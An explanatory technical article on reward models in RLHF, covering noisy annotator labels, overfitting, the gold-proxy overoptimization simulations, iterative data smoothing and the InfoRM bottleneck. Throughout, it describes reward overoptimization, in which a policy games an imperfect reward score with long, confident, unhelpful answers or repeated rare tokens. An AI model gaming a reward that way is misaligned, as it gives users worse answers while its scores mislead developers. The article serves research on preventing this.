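# Controlling the complexity of reward models to limit overfitting to preference data

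## Reward models, noisy preferences and the meaning of complexity

A reward model is a neural network that gives each response from a language model a single score, to predict which responses people would prefer. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers fit the reward model to those comparisons. They then train the language model, called the policy in reinforcement learning, to write responses that score highly. The score replaces human judgment at this stage, so the reward model's errors about people's preferences carry over into the policy's training.

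A reward model can learn errors from preference data because many of the comparisons contradict each other, and a network with billions of parameters can fit both the contradictions and the preference that most of the comparisons share. Model complexity modulation means adjusting how much the reward model can represent, in the hope that it will fit the shared preference but lack the capacity to fit the errors. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling*, used the phrase for InfoRM, a reward model that passes its input through a narrow layer of adjustable width. Other researchers delete connections or train only a small part of the network. The premise that limiting capacity helps is uncertain, since larger reward models did better than smaller ones in several experiments.

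### From a language model to a score

A language model reads text in small units called tokens. At each position it computes a long vector of numbers, the hidden state, and a final layer turns that vector into a prediction of the next token. To make a reward model, developers usually take a language model that already follows instructions and replace the final layer with a linear "scalar head", which turns the hidden state at the last token of the response into one number. Almost all of the reward model's parameters, and therefore almost all of its capacity to fit errors, come from the language model.

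The training data contain no scores, only choices. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the standard way of getting from one to the other, which rests on a statistical model of comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each item has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score gives, for two responses to one prompt,

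$$P_\theta(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_\theta(x,y^+)}}{e^{r_\theta(x,y^+)} + e^{r_\theta(x,y^-)}} = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the response that the annotator preferred and $y^-$ the one that the annotator rejected. The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferable to", $\theta$ stands for all the parameters of the network, and $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the score that the network gives response $y$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training then looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable, which is the same as minimizing the loss

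$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_i^+) - r_\theta(x_i,y_i^-)\big),$$

where $N$ is the number of preference pairs and $i$ counts through them.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it. When the two scores are equal, the loss for the pair is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the preferred response leads by 2 points, the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If the annotator clicked the wrong button and the label is reversed, the same scores give a loss of 2.13. One bad label can thus add as much to the total loss as sixteen good ones, and the network can always lower the total by moving the scores toward the bad label.

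The formula can represent genuine disagreement. If six people in ten prefer one response, the right reward gap is about 0.4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.6. But developers commonly reduce several judgments to one majority label, so the network has to infer from similar pairs that this one was close.

### How noisy the labels are

Label noise here means labels that contradict the preference the model is supposed to learn. Some of it is plain error. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes labels as judgments that people make under instructions, in a cultural context and often under time pressure, and points out that an annotator may reward a confident tone in a wrong answer. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) sorts the causes of disagreement into the data (an ambiguous text, for instance), the task (a confusing interface) and the annotators themselves.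 It also separates random variation from systematic variation. This distinction matters because a model can learn systematic variation but can at best ignore random variation.

Papers on reward models usually give only a rough figure for agreement between annotators. Miao and colleagues put it at about 60 to 70 percent. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) gives 60 to 75 percent, citing studies from 2019 to 2023. The annotators' error rate has to be inferred from their agreement rate. If every pair has a true answer and each annotator misses it independently with probability $\varepsilon$, two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is $(1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2$. Agreement of 60 percent then implies that each annotator errs on about 28 percent of pairs, and agreement of 70 percent implies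 about 18 percent.

More recently, *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reanalyzed MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons. The two experts disagreed on 50.1 percent of the items. This figure is not directly comparable with the 60 to 70 percent above, because ties count as a separate answer and many of the disagreements are between "slightly better" and "equal". Perhaps more telling, the experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 9.2 percent of the 2,885 items where each group agreed internally. Jha regards that as a lower bound, since unanimous items are presumably the easy ones. Hiring more people of the same kind would not remove this disagreement between groups.

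People also contradict themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares the scores that each annotator gave on similar prompts and counts a difference of 15 points or more as a conflict. The median annotator's scores conflicted on more than half of such pairs in the PRISM dataset and on roughly a third in another dataset, PluriHarms. Some of these conflicts may be reasonable because the prompts are not identical, but it would be hard to explain a rate above half this way.

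Dataset builders often report much higher agreement, largely because they have removed conflicting judgments. They usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly; the weighted version penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. For the helpfulness ratings in *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa rose from 0.465 after the first round of annotation to 0.706 after quality checks. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.89, but its annotation process collected at least three judgments per sample, kept the three that agreed best, and discarded the sample if even those three lay far apart. The 0.89 therefore describes the filtered dataset and is a poor measure of how often people agree. With the discarded judgments put back, *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues,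 2024) found a kappa of 0.389 for preferences in HelpSteer2, and 0.268 for MultiPref.

Some of this disagreement reflects differences in preference or interpretation rather than error. Zhang and colleagues took pairs on which annotators had clearly diverged (about 39 percent of MultiPref and 24 percent of HelpSteer2) and read samples to find the causes. More than 75 percent of the disagreements involved matters such as length, technical depth or a prompt that allowed two readings. Verbosity played a part in 38 percent of the MultiPref sample and 44 percent of the HelpSteer2 sample. Mistakes in a response, which one annotator may have missed or thought minor, played a part in 14 and 24 percent, respectively. A label can therefore accurately record one person's preference and still be noise for a reward model meant to learn the majority's. Restricting the model so that it ignores such labels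 means deciding whose preference it should learn. The standard reward models in the same study predicted nearly as decisive a winner on contested pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed, even when the training data included every individual judgment.

Label noise also differs from the problem of distracting features, which are parts of the input that have no bearing on the preference. A reward model can learn to rely on these features even when every label is correct. For example, if longer answers happen to be better throughout the training pairs, the model can learn to score length.

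### Overfitting and overoptimization

A reward model overfits when it fits its training preference pairs better and better while its predictions on held-out pairs get worse. Detecting this requires only a held-out set of pairs, not a policy. Held-out labels also contain errors. If a quarter of them are wrong, a model that had learned the true preference exactly would still match only 75 percent of them.

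Overoptimization can appear when a policy is trained on a reward model's score. At first the score and the true quality of the responses both rise, but eventually quality falls while the score keeps rising. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where training and held-out accuracy measure the same task on different data. An overoptimized policy does improve at what the reward model measures, but that was never quite the goal. Typical results are long, confident, unhelpful answers, or repetitions of a rare token that happens to raise the score.

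Miao and colleagues argue that a complex reward model fits trivial features of its training samples, generalizes poorly to the new responses the policy produces as it changes, and so leads to overoptimization. Testing this causal claim requires measuring each step separately. Developers commonly penalize the policy for moving far from its starting point, which can limit overoptimization but does not change the reward model's complexity.

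### The gold and proxy simulation

Measuring overoptimization directly is expensive because people would have to judge responses at every stage of policy training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the people with a model, and many later studies copy this design.

The researchers began with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model, and treated its score as the ground truth. A policy generated pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the gold model labeled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. The researchers held out 10 percent of the resulting 100,000 comparisons and used the rest to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores, which would be too expensive to do with human judges.

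They optimized in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling the policy writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest; in reinforcement learning the policy's own parameters change. In both cases the researchers recorded how far the resulting distribution of responses had moved from the original one, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. With $d$ as the square root of that divergence, the gold score $R$ closely followed

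$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha' - \beta' \log d),$$

where the researchers fitted the coefficients $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\alpha'$ and $\beta'$ to each setting. The $\alpha$ terms describe the early gains and the $\beta$ terms the later losses. For best-of-$n$ the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and past that point more optimization makes the responses worse.

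The gold model in this experiment never mislabeled a pair, so label errors cannot be the only cause of overoptimization, and a reward model that ignored every bad label could still be overoptimized. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data, where the link between proxy and gold scores weakens. They also show that if the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, selecting for a high proxy score still raises the expected gold score, though by less than the proxy score suggests. Such noise alone would therefore not cause the decline. However, they found some weak evidence that proxies with equal loss on held-out pairs hold up equally well under optimization, which would make ordinary overfitting worth preventing for the policy's sake.

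Coste and colleagues rebuilt the simulation from openly available models and added the missing errors. Their gold model has 7 billion parameters, their proxies have 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion, and the preference data cover 46,000 prompts. In one version of the data, they reversed 25 percent of the labels. That matches annotators who agree 62.5 percent of the time, by the arithmetic above, which is near the low end of the published range. They cite 25 percent disagreement as their reason, but that would imply an error rate of only about 15 percent, so they added somewhat more noise than it justifies.

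Later experiments that use this design have the same limits. Mislabeling a fixed share of pairs mimics careless annotators, but not a group of annotators who all prefer short answers. The gold and proxy models are also both language models with similar training, so they may resemble each other more than either resembles a person. Gao and colleagues warn that the setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels people give and what they want.

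### Capacity and effective complexity

"Complexity" can refer to two properties of a reward model. Capacity is the range of functions the network could represent, which its size and structure determine before training begins. Effective complexity is how much of that range training uses. A large network trained with early stopping or a penalty on elaborate solutions may end up with a simpler scoring rule than a small network trained until it fits every preference pair. The number of parameters is therefore not enough to predict which network will learn more of the errors in the data.

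Several design choices change capacity, or at least the part of it that training can reach:

- Parameter count: a smaller underlying language model can represent fewer scoring rules.
- Bottleneck width: an intermediate layer with few dimensions limits how much about a response can reach the score.
- Connections: removing some of the weights between units leaves a sparser network.
- Number of trained parameters: freezing most of the language model confines learning to the few weights that can still change.

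Two others leave capacity alone and change effective complexity:

- Penalties: an extra term in the loss, on large weights for example, makes an elaborate fit expensive without making it impossible.
- Training time: fewer passes over the data give the network less opportunity to fit individual pairs.

The most widely used control is training time. According to Lambert, most reward models have no regularization beyond the loss, and developers usually make a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting. Coste and colleagues trained for five passes. Gao and colleagues found that training for four passes instead of one did not change the gold score, but their labels contained no errors for the extra passes to fit.

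## Why a flexible reward model fits the errors in preference labels

Take 100 preference pairs, and suppose that for each of them 75 percent of annotators would prefer the first response. Each pair gets one label from one annotator, so about 75 labels favor the first response and about 25 favor the second. The best reward model would give the first response a lead of $\ln 3$, or about 1.10 points, in every pair, because $\sigma(1.10) = 0.75$. Its average loss on a fresh label would be

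$$0.75\,\log\tfrac{4}{3} + 0.25\,\log 4 \approx 0.56 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit of loss that natural logarithms give. A model that scores the two responses equally, and so only guesses, has a loss of 0.69.

### One label per pair

A flexible reward model can fit a separate reward gap to each pair. Each pair has only one label, and the loss on that label keeps falling as the gap grows in the label's favor, so no finite gap minimizes it. Training pushes the gap toward plus infinity for about three quarters of the pairs and toward minus infinity for the rest, where the annotator happened to hold the minority view.

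If training stops when the gaps reach plus or minus 5, the loss on the training labels is nearly zero. A fresh label differs from the training label with probability $2 \times 0.75 \times 0.25 = 0.375$, and the loss is about 5 nats when it does, so the expected loss on fresh labels is about 1.88 nats. Predicting 50% for every pair would give a loss of only 0.69 nats. Each further point of gap adds about 0.375 nats to the expected loss on fresh labels.

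The opposite extreme is a model with a single gap that all 100 pairs share. It can only match the overall proportion, which it estimates with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25/100} \approx 0.043$. Its gap will usually be between 0.7 and 1.6, and it has less than a one in a million chance of favoring the wrong response. The 25 minority labels still affect the shared gap, but they move it toward the right value.

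| Model | Loss on training labels | Expected loss on fresh labels |
|---|---|---|
| Separate gap for each pair, ±5 | 0.01 | 1.88 |
| Separate gap for each pair, ±1.10 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Separate gap for each pair, ±0.51 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Equal scores | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| One gap shared by 100 pairs | 0.56 | 0.57 |

Oversized gaps cause only part of the damage. Fitting each pair's gap separately can achieve 0.51 at best here, which barely improves on guessing because a quarter of the gaps still have the wrong sign. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a penalty that keeps the best-fitting gap finite. That would prevent the result in the first row of the table, but achieving the result in the last row requires evidence from other pairs.

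Using one shared reward gap for all pairs increases the loss when the pairs differ. Suppose that annotators favor the first response 95 percent of the time in half the pairs and 55 percent in the other half. The average is still 75 percent, but the loss with a single shared gap is now about 0.12 nats above the ideal, even with unlimited data. With two gaps, one for each half, the loss would be only about 0.01 nats above the ideal if each gap were fitted to 50 labels. A model of intermediate flexibility is therefore best in this example.

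A neural network falls between these extremes. It shares its parameters across all pairs but can also learn exceptions for particular ones (large networks can memorize even randomly assigned labels). Preference data leave plenty of room for this because they contain few comparisons per response. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) contrasts reward modeling with a public ranking of 130 language models, where 1.7 million comparisons gave each model an average of more than 26,000 matches. In a typical reward-model dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so $N$ responses provide $N/2$ comparisons, far fewer than the roughly $N \log N$ that theory requires to score them separately. The network must get the rest of its evidence from similarities between responses.

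### A stray comparison and a remedy

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, traced both overfitting and overoptimization to comparisons that are too rare for their label errors to average out. They analyzed a multi-armed bandit instead of a language model. In this standard simplified problem, a policy chooses among a few fixed options, and the reward model is a table with one freely adjustable score per option.

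Their smallest example has three options. A has a true reward of 1, and B and C have 0, so by the Bradley–Terry formula A beats either of the others 73 percent of the time. The dataset contains 1,000 comparisons of A with B but only one of A with C. The fitted gap between A and B is close to 1, while the gap between A and C grows without bound in favor of whichever option won their single comparison. C wins that comparison with probability 0.27, and a policy that follows the fitted scores then chooses C every time and earns 0 instead of 1.

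The theorem generalizes this example. For any number of comparisons $n$ above 500, there is a three-option problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the fully fitted scores have an expected loss on fresh labels that exceeds the ideal by an arbitrarily large amount. In this problem, each comparison has a $1/n$ chance of involving A and C. The dataset contains exactly one such comparison with probability at least 0.36, and C wins it with probability above 0.26, so both happen with probability at least 0.09. When they do, the resulting policy also loses the full difference in reward between the best option and the others.

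The result depends on two features of the construction. First, the table can give C any score without affecting the others. Second, A–C comparisons make up a smaller share of the data as the dataset grows, so there are only ever a few of them. If that share were fixed, the estimates would converge to the true rewards. Real preference data probably resemble the construction more than the fixed-share case, because each new prompt brings responses that nobody has compared before.

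The bandit also explains why a single pass over the data works fairly well. Zhu and colleagues prove that after one gradient step from equal scores, an option's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses, which is about 460 for A and at most 1 for C. With further steps, the gap between A and B settles because A has both wins and losses against B. C has one win and no losses, so its score keeps rising until, after enough passes, it overtakes A's. Stopping early keeps the part of the fit that many comparisons support and leaves out most of the effect of the stray one.

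Their remedy, iterative data smoothing, changes the labels as training proceeds. Each label $y$ starts at 1 or 0. After every pass, the algorithm moves it toward the model's own prediction:

$$y \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,y + \eta\,\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_1) - r_\theta(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses and $\eta$ sets the speed. For a comparison that the data repeat many times, the model learns the preference before the label has moved much. For a rare one, the scores have hardly moved from equality, so the prediction is near one half and the label drifts there too. With $\eta = 0.7$, the value in the neural-network experiments, a stray label of 1 would fall to 0.65 after one pass and 0.55 after two, provided that the model's prediction stayed at one half. By then it exerts little pressure on the scores.

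Smoothing still has to be stopped early. Zhu and colleagues prove that if the algorithm runs until nothing changes, every label reaches one half and all the scores become equal. Their accuracy guarantee covers only an intermediate period, after the scores of frequent pairs have converged but before their labels have moved far toward one half. A second version, which weights each pair by the model's confidence, has the true rewards among its possible end points, but it overfitted in preliminary experiments and did worse than the first version.

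In the bandit simulation, with 60 comparisons and 10 or 20 options, standard training overfitted but smoothing did not. The policy trained on the smoothed scores reached the highest reward, although the researchers ran only one random seed. Another method, which lowers the scores of rarely compared options, also failed, possibly because the scores had no upper limit.

The neural-network experiment used Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. A reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the gold model and generated noisy labels using the Bradley–Terry formula. The researchers trained proxy models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Under standard training, the loss on test pairs began to rise after one or two passes through the data, while under smoothing it fell until it leveled off. Larger models improved more after the first pass, and Zhu and colleagues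 tentatively attribute this to larger models estimating the labels better. If so, size would be an advantage, at least for a method that uses the model to correct its own training data.

They next trained a policy against the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss from each method. The gold score fell within a few thousand steps for the standard reward model and kept rising for the smoothed one. Since the standard model had also been stopped at its lowest validation loss, early stopping alone did not prevent overoptimization here. Part of the difference may come from scale, however. Softer labels produce smaller score gaps, and the researchers used the same coefficient for the penalty on the policy's movement with both reward models, so the smoothed one may have pushed the policy less hard.

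### Correlated comparisons in InstructGPT

In 2022, OpenAI's researchers saw overfitting within a single pass over the data while training InstructGPT, an early language model that learned to follow instructions through RLHF. To collect data quickly, they asked annotators to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses yields $K(K-1)/2$ preference pairs, so each task produced between 6 and 36 pairs.

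They first shuffled all these pairs into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted during the first pass. Each response appeared in $K-1$ pairs, so the model could be updated on the same text up to eight times. The labels were also strongly correlated. If an annotator misjudged one response out of nine, that mistake could reverse as many as eight comparisons, which were then treated as independent evidence. Such a dataset contains much less information than its number of pairs suggests.

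The researchers stopped the overfitting by keeping all the comparisons from one prompt together and averaging their losses in a single update. This also saved computation, because the network processed each response only once. They reported much better accuracy and loss on held-out data. They did not separate the effect of mistaken labels from that of seeing the same responses repeatedly, so the result is only indirect evidence about label noise. But it shows that overfitting can depend on how developers arrange the data, since the 6-billion-parameter model had the same capacity before and after.

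With enough comparisons, even very noisy labels can leave the overall pattern intact. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew labels once from the Bradley–Terry formula and held them fixed, so that 33.6 percent of 300,000 labels differed from their noiseless versions. The scaling trend predicted by its theory persisted, with a slightly looser fit. The proposed explanation is that noisy labels require more samples before the errors average out. This agrees with the example above, where minority labels could not distort the estimate of the shared gap as long as there were many labels to pool.

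### Preferences that no score can fit

Averaging removes random errors, but a group of annotators can disagree in a way that no single score represents. Suppose three people rank three responses from best to worst as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Social choice theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. To match all three majorities, a reward model would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A, which is impossible.

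In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) ask how this problem depends on which responses the reward model can distinguish. They write the score as $r = g(\phi)$, where the representation $\phi$ is the set of features the network computes from a prompt and response, and $g$ is the scalar head. Two responses with identical features must therefore receive the same score.

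Let $\bar p$ be the probability, averaged over annotators, that someone prefers one response to the other. Let $\tilde p_\phi$ be the average of $\bar p$ over all the pairs that $\phi$ cannot tell apart. If $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the loss of an ideal predictor that knows every $\bar p$, the excess loss of any reward model built on $\phi$ is exactly

$$\mathcal{L}(r) - \mathcal{L}^* = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p \,\|\, \tilde p_\phi)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p_\phi \,\|\, \sigma(\Delta r))\big],$$

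where $\Delta r$ is the score gap, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over prompts and pairs. The first term, the embedding loss, measures the distinctions that the representation throws away. The second, the agreement cost, measures how far the remaining preferences are from fitting any scores the model gives.

A representation that treats all responses alike has no agreement cost but a large embedding loss. Separating every response eliminates the embedding loss but exposes every cycle. In the three-response circle, each response is preferred to the next with probability 2/3, which requires a score gap of $\ln 2$. The three gaps would have to sum to $3 \ln 2$, about 2.08, but score gaps around a circle always sum to zero.

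The circle also shows a limit of the argument, because a more detailed representation can turn embedding loss into agreement cost without reducing the total. Whether the representation merges A and C or separates all three responses, the best available scores are equal and the excess loss is about 0.057 nats per pair. That loss is all embedding loss in the first case and all agreement cost in the second.

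The decomposition holds for any representation, but Dong and colleagues need further assumptions to argue for a tradeoff. They assume that each annotator has a fixed utility for every response and chooses with random noise that produces Bradley–Terry probabilities. They also assume that representations are nested, so a pair of responses that looks the same in a larger representation also looks the same in a smaller one, and that the score gaps stay within limits set by $\tilde p_\phi$. Under these conditions, they prove that a lower bound on the embedding loss falls as the representation grows, while a lower bound on the agreement cost rises.

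Lower bounds that move in opposite directions do not prove that the total loss is lowest at an intermediate size. With nested representations, a head on the larger one can leave the extra features unused and reproduce any score possible with the smaller one, so the best achievable loss cannot rise with size unless the limits on the gaps interfere. Dong and colleagues did often find the lowest total loss at an intermediate size, both in simulations and in data on jokes, sushi and chatbot responses. The simulations used nested representations, so the rise at larger sizes there presumably came from imperfect fitting or estimation.

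More importantly for label noise, the theory assumes that the true values of $\bar p$ are known, so there is no sampling error and therefore no stray labels to memorize. In the worked example, a richer representation does harm because each extra distinction leaves fewer labels to average. Dong and colleagues identify a separate problem, systematic disagreement. Reducing the reward model's capacity can prevent it from representing that disagreement but cannot resolve it.

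### Why policy training finds the errors

A held-out test weights errors by how often they occur, whereas policy training weights them by how much they raise the score. Suppose a reward model is ideal except that it scores one response in a thousand 10 points too high, and that annotators would reject such responses three times in four. About 0.2 percent of held-out pairs would contain one. The expected loss would rise from 0.56 to 0.57 and accuracy would fall by a tenth of a percentage point, which few developers would notice.

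If 0.1 percent of the policy's output consists of overrated responses, best-of-$n$ sampling with $n = 1{,}000$ will draw at least one of them 63 percent of the time, and will then almost certainly choose it. Reinforcement learning can be worse. When training balances the score $r$ against a KL penalty with weight $\lambda$, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each response by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 1$ and all other responses scored equally, the overrated ones would grow to about 88 percent of the policy's output.

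Selecting the highest-scoring response also magnifies ordinary small errors. If the scores of $n$ equally good responses differ only by normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score exceeds the average by nearly $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ for large $n$. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses this standard result to analyze best-of-$n$. For 1,000 responses, the formula gives a gap of at most 3.7 points, all of it error. When the responses also differ in quality, Gao and colleagues show that quality and error contribute to the winner's apparent advantage in proportion to their variances. If quality has four times the variance of the error, a fifth of that advantage comes from error. The fraction grows when the reward model has fitted label noise.

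Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it affects any decision that optimizes an estimate. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which an accurate, calibrated model is fitted to data from randomized treatments and checked on separate data. The treatment it recommends still achieves nothing, because data were sparse around that treatment and the model was wrong there. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar two-response example for RLHF, in which training lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward model looked predictive beforehand.

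*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found that as selection becomes stronger, true quality may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then recover, or fall from the start. Accuracy on held-out pairs may not predict which of these will happen. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a setting where the gold score hardly dropped as the policy moved away from its starting point, but this did not hold in other settings, and the paper concluded that accuracy alone may be insufficient to predict overoptimization.

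In Zhu and colleagues' second experiment, on summaries of Reddit posts, test accuracy did not drop much under standard training, and the two methods differed only slightly in loss and accuracy. The gold scores of the resulting policies still differed significantly. This fits poorly with Gao and colleagues' weak evidence that proxies with equal held-out loss hold up equally well under optimization, though the losses here were close rather than equal. The smaller scale of the smoothed scores may also have contributed to the difference in gold scores.

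Held-out loss can miss much of the benefit or harm of limiting a reward model's complexity. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives a theoretical bound in which the effect of reward errors on the trained policy depends on two separate quantities, the reward model's training error and a coverage coefficient that grows as the policy's responses depart from the training data. Limiting capacity may reduce the errors that come from noisy labels, but it does not add comparisons for the responses the policy moves toward, so the reward model must still extrapolate to them.

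## InfoRM: setting complexity by the width of a bottleneck

In the first version of their InfoRM paper (February 2024), Miao and colleagues equated contradictory preference data with the older machine learning problem of training on noisy labels. A common remedy for noisy labels is to make the model less complex, and they considered this especially important for reward models because the underlying language models are so large. InfoRM's narrow layer was meant to reduce complexity, and they called the choice of its width "an effective mechanism for model complexity modulation".

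InfoRM also adds a penalty on the information that the bottleneck layer carries. According to the paper, this penalty filters out irrelevant features, while a narrow layer protects the model from contradictory labels. The claim about width needs more support. The noisy-label research that the paper cites uses regularization to lower effective complexity, whereas narrowing a layer lowers capacity, and evidence for one does not automatically apply to the other.

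In *InfoRM*, the conference version of the paper, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dropped the phrase "model complexity modulation" and the comparison with noisy labels. They instead blamed overoptimization on "reward misgeneralization", meaning reliance on distracting features such as length. The extended journal version, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), kept that explanation. The conference version still includes simulations with a quarter of the labels reversed, and the model itself changed little. Whether the bottleneck's width can stop a reward model from fitting bad labels therefore depends on how the layer works.

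### The objective

Mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero when the two are independent. InfoRM starts from the objective

$$\max_\theta \; I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S \mid Y),$$

where $X$ is a prompt together with a response, $S$ is the representation in the narrow layer (the information bottleneck) and $Y$ is the preference label.

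The first term measures how well the representation predicts the label. It is at most $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, because the label has only two possible values. If a quarter of annotators dissent on every pair, as in the earlier example of 100 pairs, even perfect knowledge of the shared preference provides only 0.13 nats. The second term measures what the representation retains about the text beyond what the label reveals, such as its topic or wording. A long response could easily contain hundreds of nats of this extra information. The bottleneck weight $\beta$ sets how many nats of predictive information are needed to justify keeping one nat of extra information.

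Computing either term exactly would require knowing the distribution of all possible texts. Miao and colleagues instead maximize a lower bound on the objective, using approximations from the deep variational information bottleneck, a 2016 method by other researchers.

They begin by removing the condition on $Y$. They assume that $X$ affects $Y$ only through $S$, so that once the representation is known, the text provides no further information about the label. It follows that

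$$I(X;S \mid Y) = I(X;S) - I(X;Y) \le I(X;S).$$

The assumption is true of the model's own predictions, but annotators read the text, not the representation. The inequality holds without this assumption. The network computes $S$ from the text and random noise without seeing the label, so $I(X;S \mid Y) = I(X;S) - I(S;Y)$, which is still at most $I(X;S)$.

Next comes an upper bound on $I(X;S)$. This quantity is the average KL divergence between $p(s \mid x)$, the distribution of representations for one text, and $p(s)$, the distribution across all texts. Since $p(s)$ is unknown, they substitute a standard normal distribution $p_0(s)$, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every dimension:

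$$I(X;S) = \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(s \mid x)\,\|\,p(s)\big] \le \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(s \mid x)\,\|\,p_0(s)\big].$$

The right side exceeds the left by the KL divergence between $p(s)$ and $p_0(s)$, which can't be negative. The penalty therefore overestimates the information in the bottleneck unless the representations, taken together, follow the standard normal distribution.

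The term $I(S;Y)$ needs a lower bound. If $q(y \mid s)$ is the probability that the model gives the recorded label, then

$$I(S;Y) \ge \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(y \mid s)\big] + H(Y),$$

where $H(Y)$, the uncertainty about the label before anyone sees the text, is a constant that training cannot change. Dropping it leaves the familiar log-probability of the recorded choices, minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. Maximizing this expression cannot push the original objective below the value of the bound, although the two may differ considerably.

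### From text to reward

InfoRM's encoder is a language model with a new final layer. For each prompt and response, this layer turns the hidden state into $2K$ numbers, where $K$ is the bottleneck width. Half of them are means $\mu_k(x)$ and the other half are standard deviations $\tau_k(x)$. The representation is a random draw from the resulting normal distribution:

$$s_k = \mu_k(x) + \tau_k(x)\,\epsilon_k, \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

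This way of writing the draw is called the reparameterization trick. It confines the randomness to $\epsilon_k$, so training can adjust the means and standard deviations by ordinary gradient descent. Without it, the gradient could not backpropagate through the random draw to the language model.

A small neural network $g$ then turns the $K$ numbers into one reward, $g(s)$. With $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ for the prompt of pair $i$ together with its preferred and rejected responses, and $s_i^+$ and $s_i^-$ for their sampled representations, the training loss is

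$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big\{ -\log\sigma\big(g(s_i^+) - g(s_i^-)\big) + \beta\big[D(x_i^+) + D(x_i^-)\big] \Big\}.$$

Here $D(x)$ is the KL divergence between the representation's distribution and the standard normal. The first part of the loss is the same as for a standard reward model, except that the scores now contain noise. To save computation, a single independent draw of the noise for each response approximates the average over all possible draws. In the conference version, Miao and colleagues also include the noise in their formula for the reward. Under that formula, the same response could receive slightly different scores each time it is evaluated, which developers could avoid by passing the means to $g$ without the noise.

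For normal distributions the KL divergence has a closed form:

$$D(x) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\mu_k(x)^2 + \tau_k(x)^2 - 1 - \ln \tau_k(x)^2\Big).$$

A dimension with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 contributes nothing to this sum. With mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, it contributes $\frac{1}{2}(1 + 0.25 - 1 + 1.386)$, or about 0.82 nats. Moving the mean away from zero accounts for 0.50 of this, and reducing the noise accounts for 0.32. Both changes make responses easier for $g$ to distinguish, which is why the formula penalizes them.

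### Choosing the width

Developers set the width by hand before training, and it stays fixed throughout. "Modulation" here means comparing separately trained models rather than adjusting one model as it learns.

Because a wider bottleneck can represent more complicated preferences, Miao and colleagues advise using the greatest width that does not lead to overoptimization. For each width tested, a developer would have to train a reward model, train a policy against it, and check the policy's responses for overoptimization.

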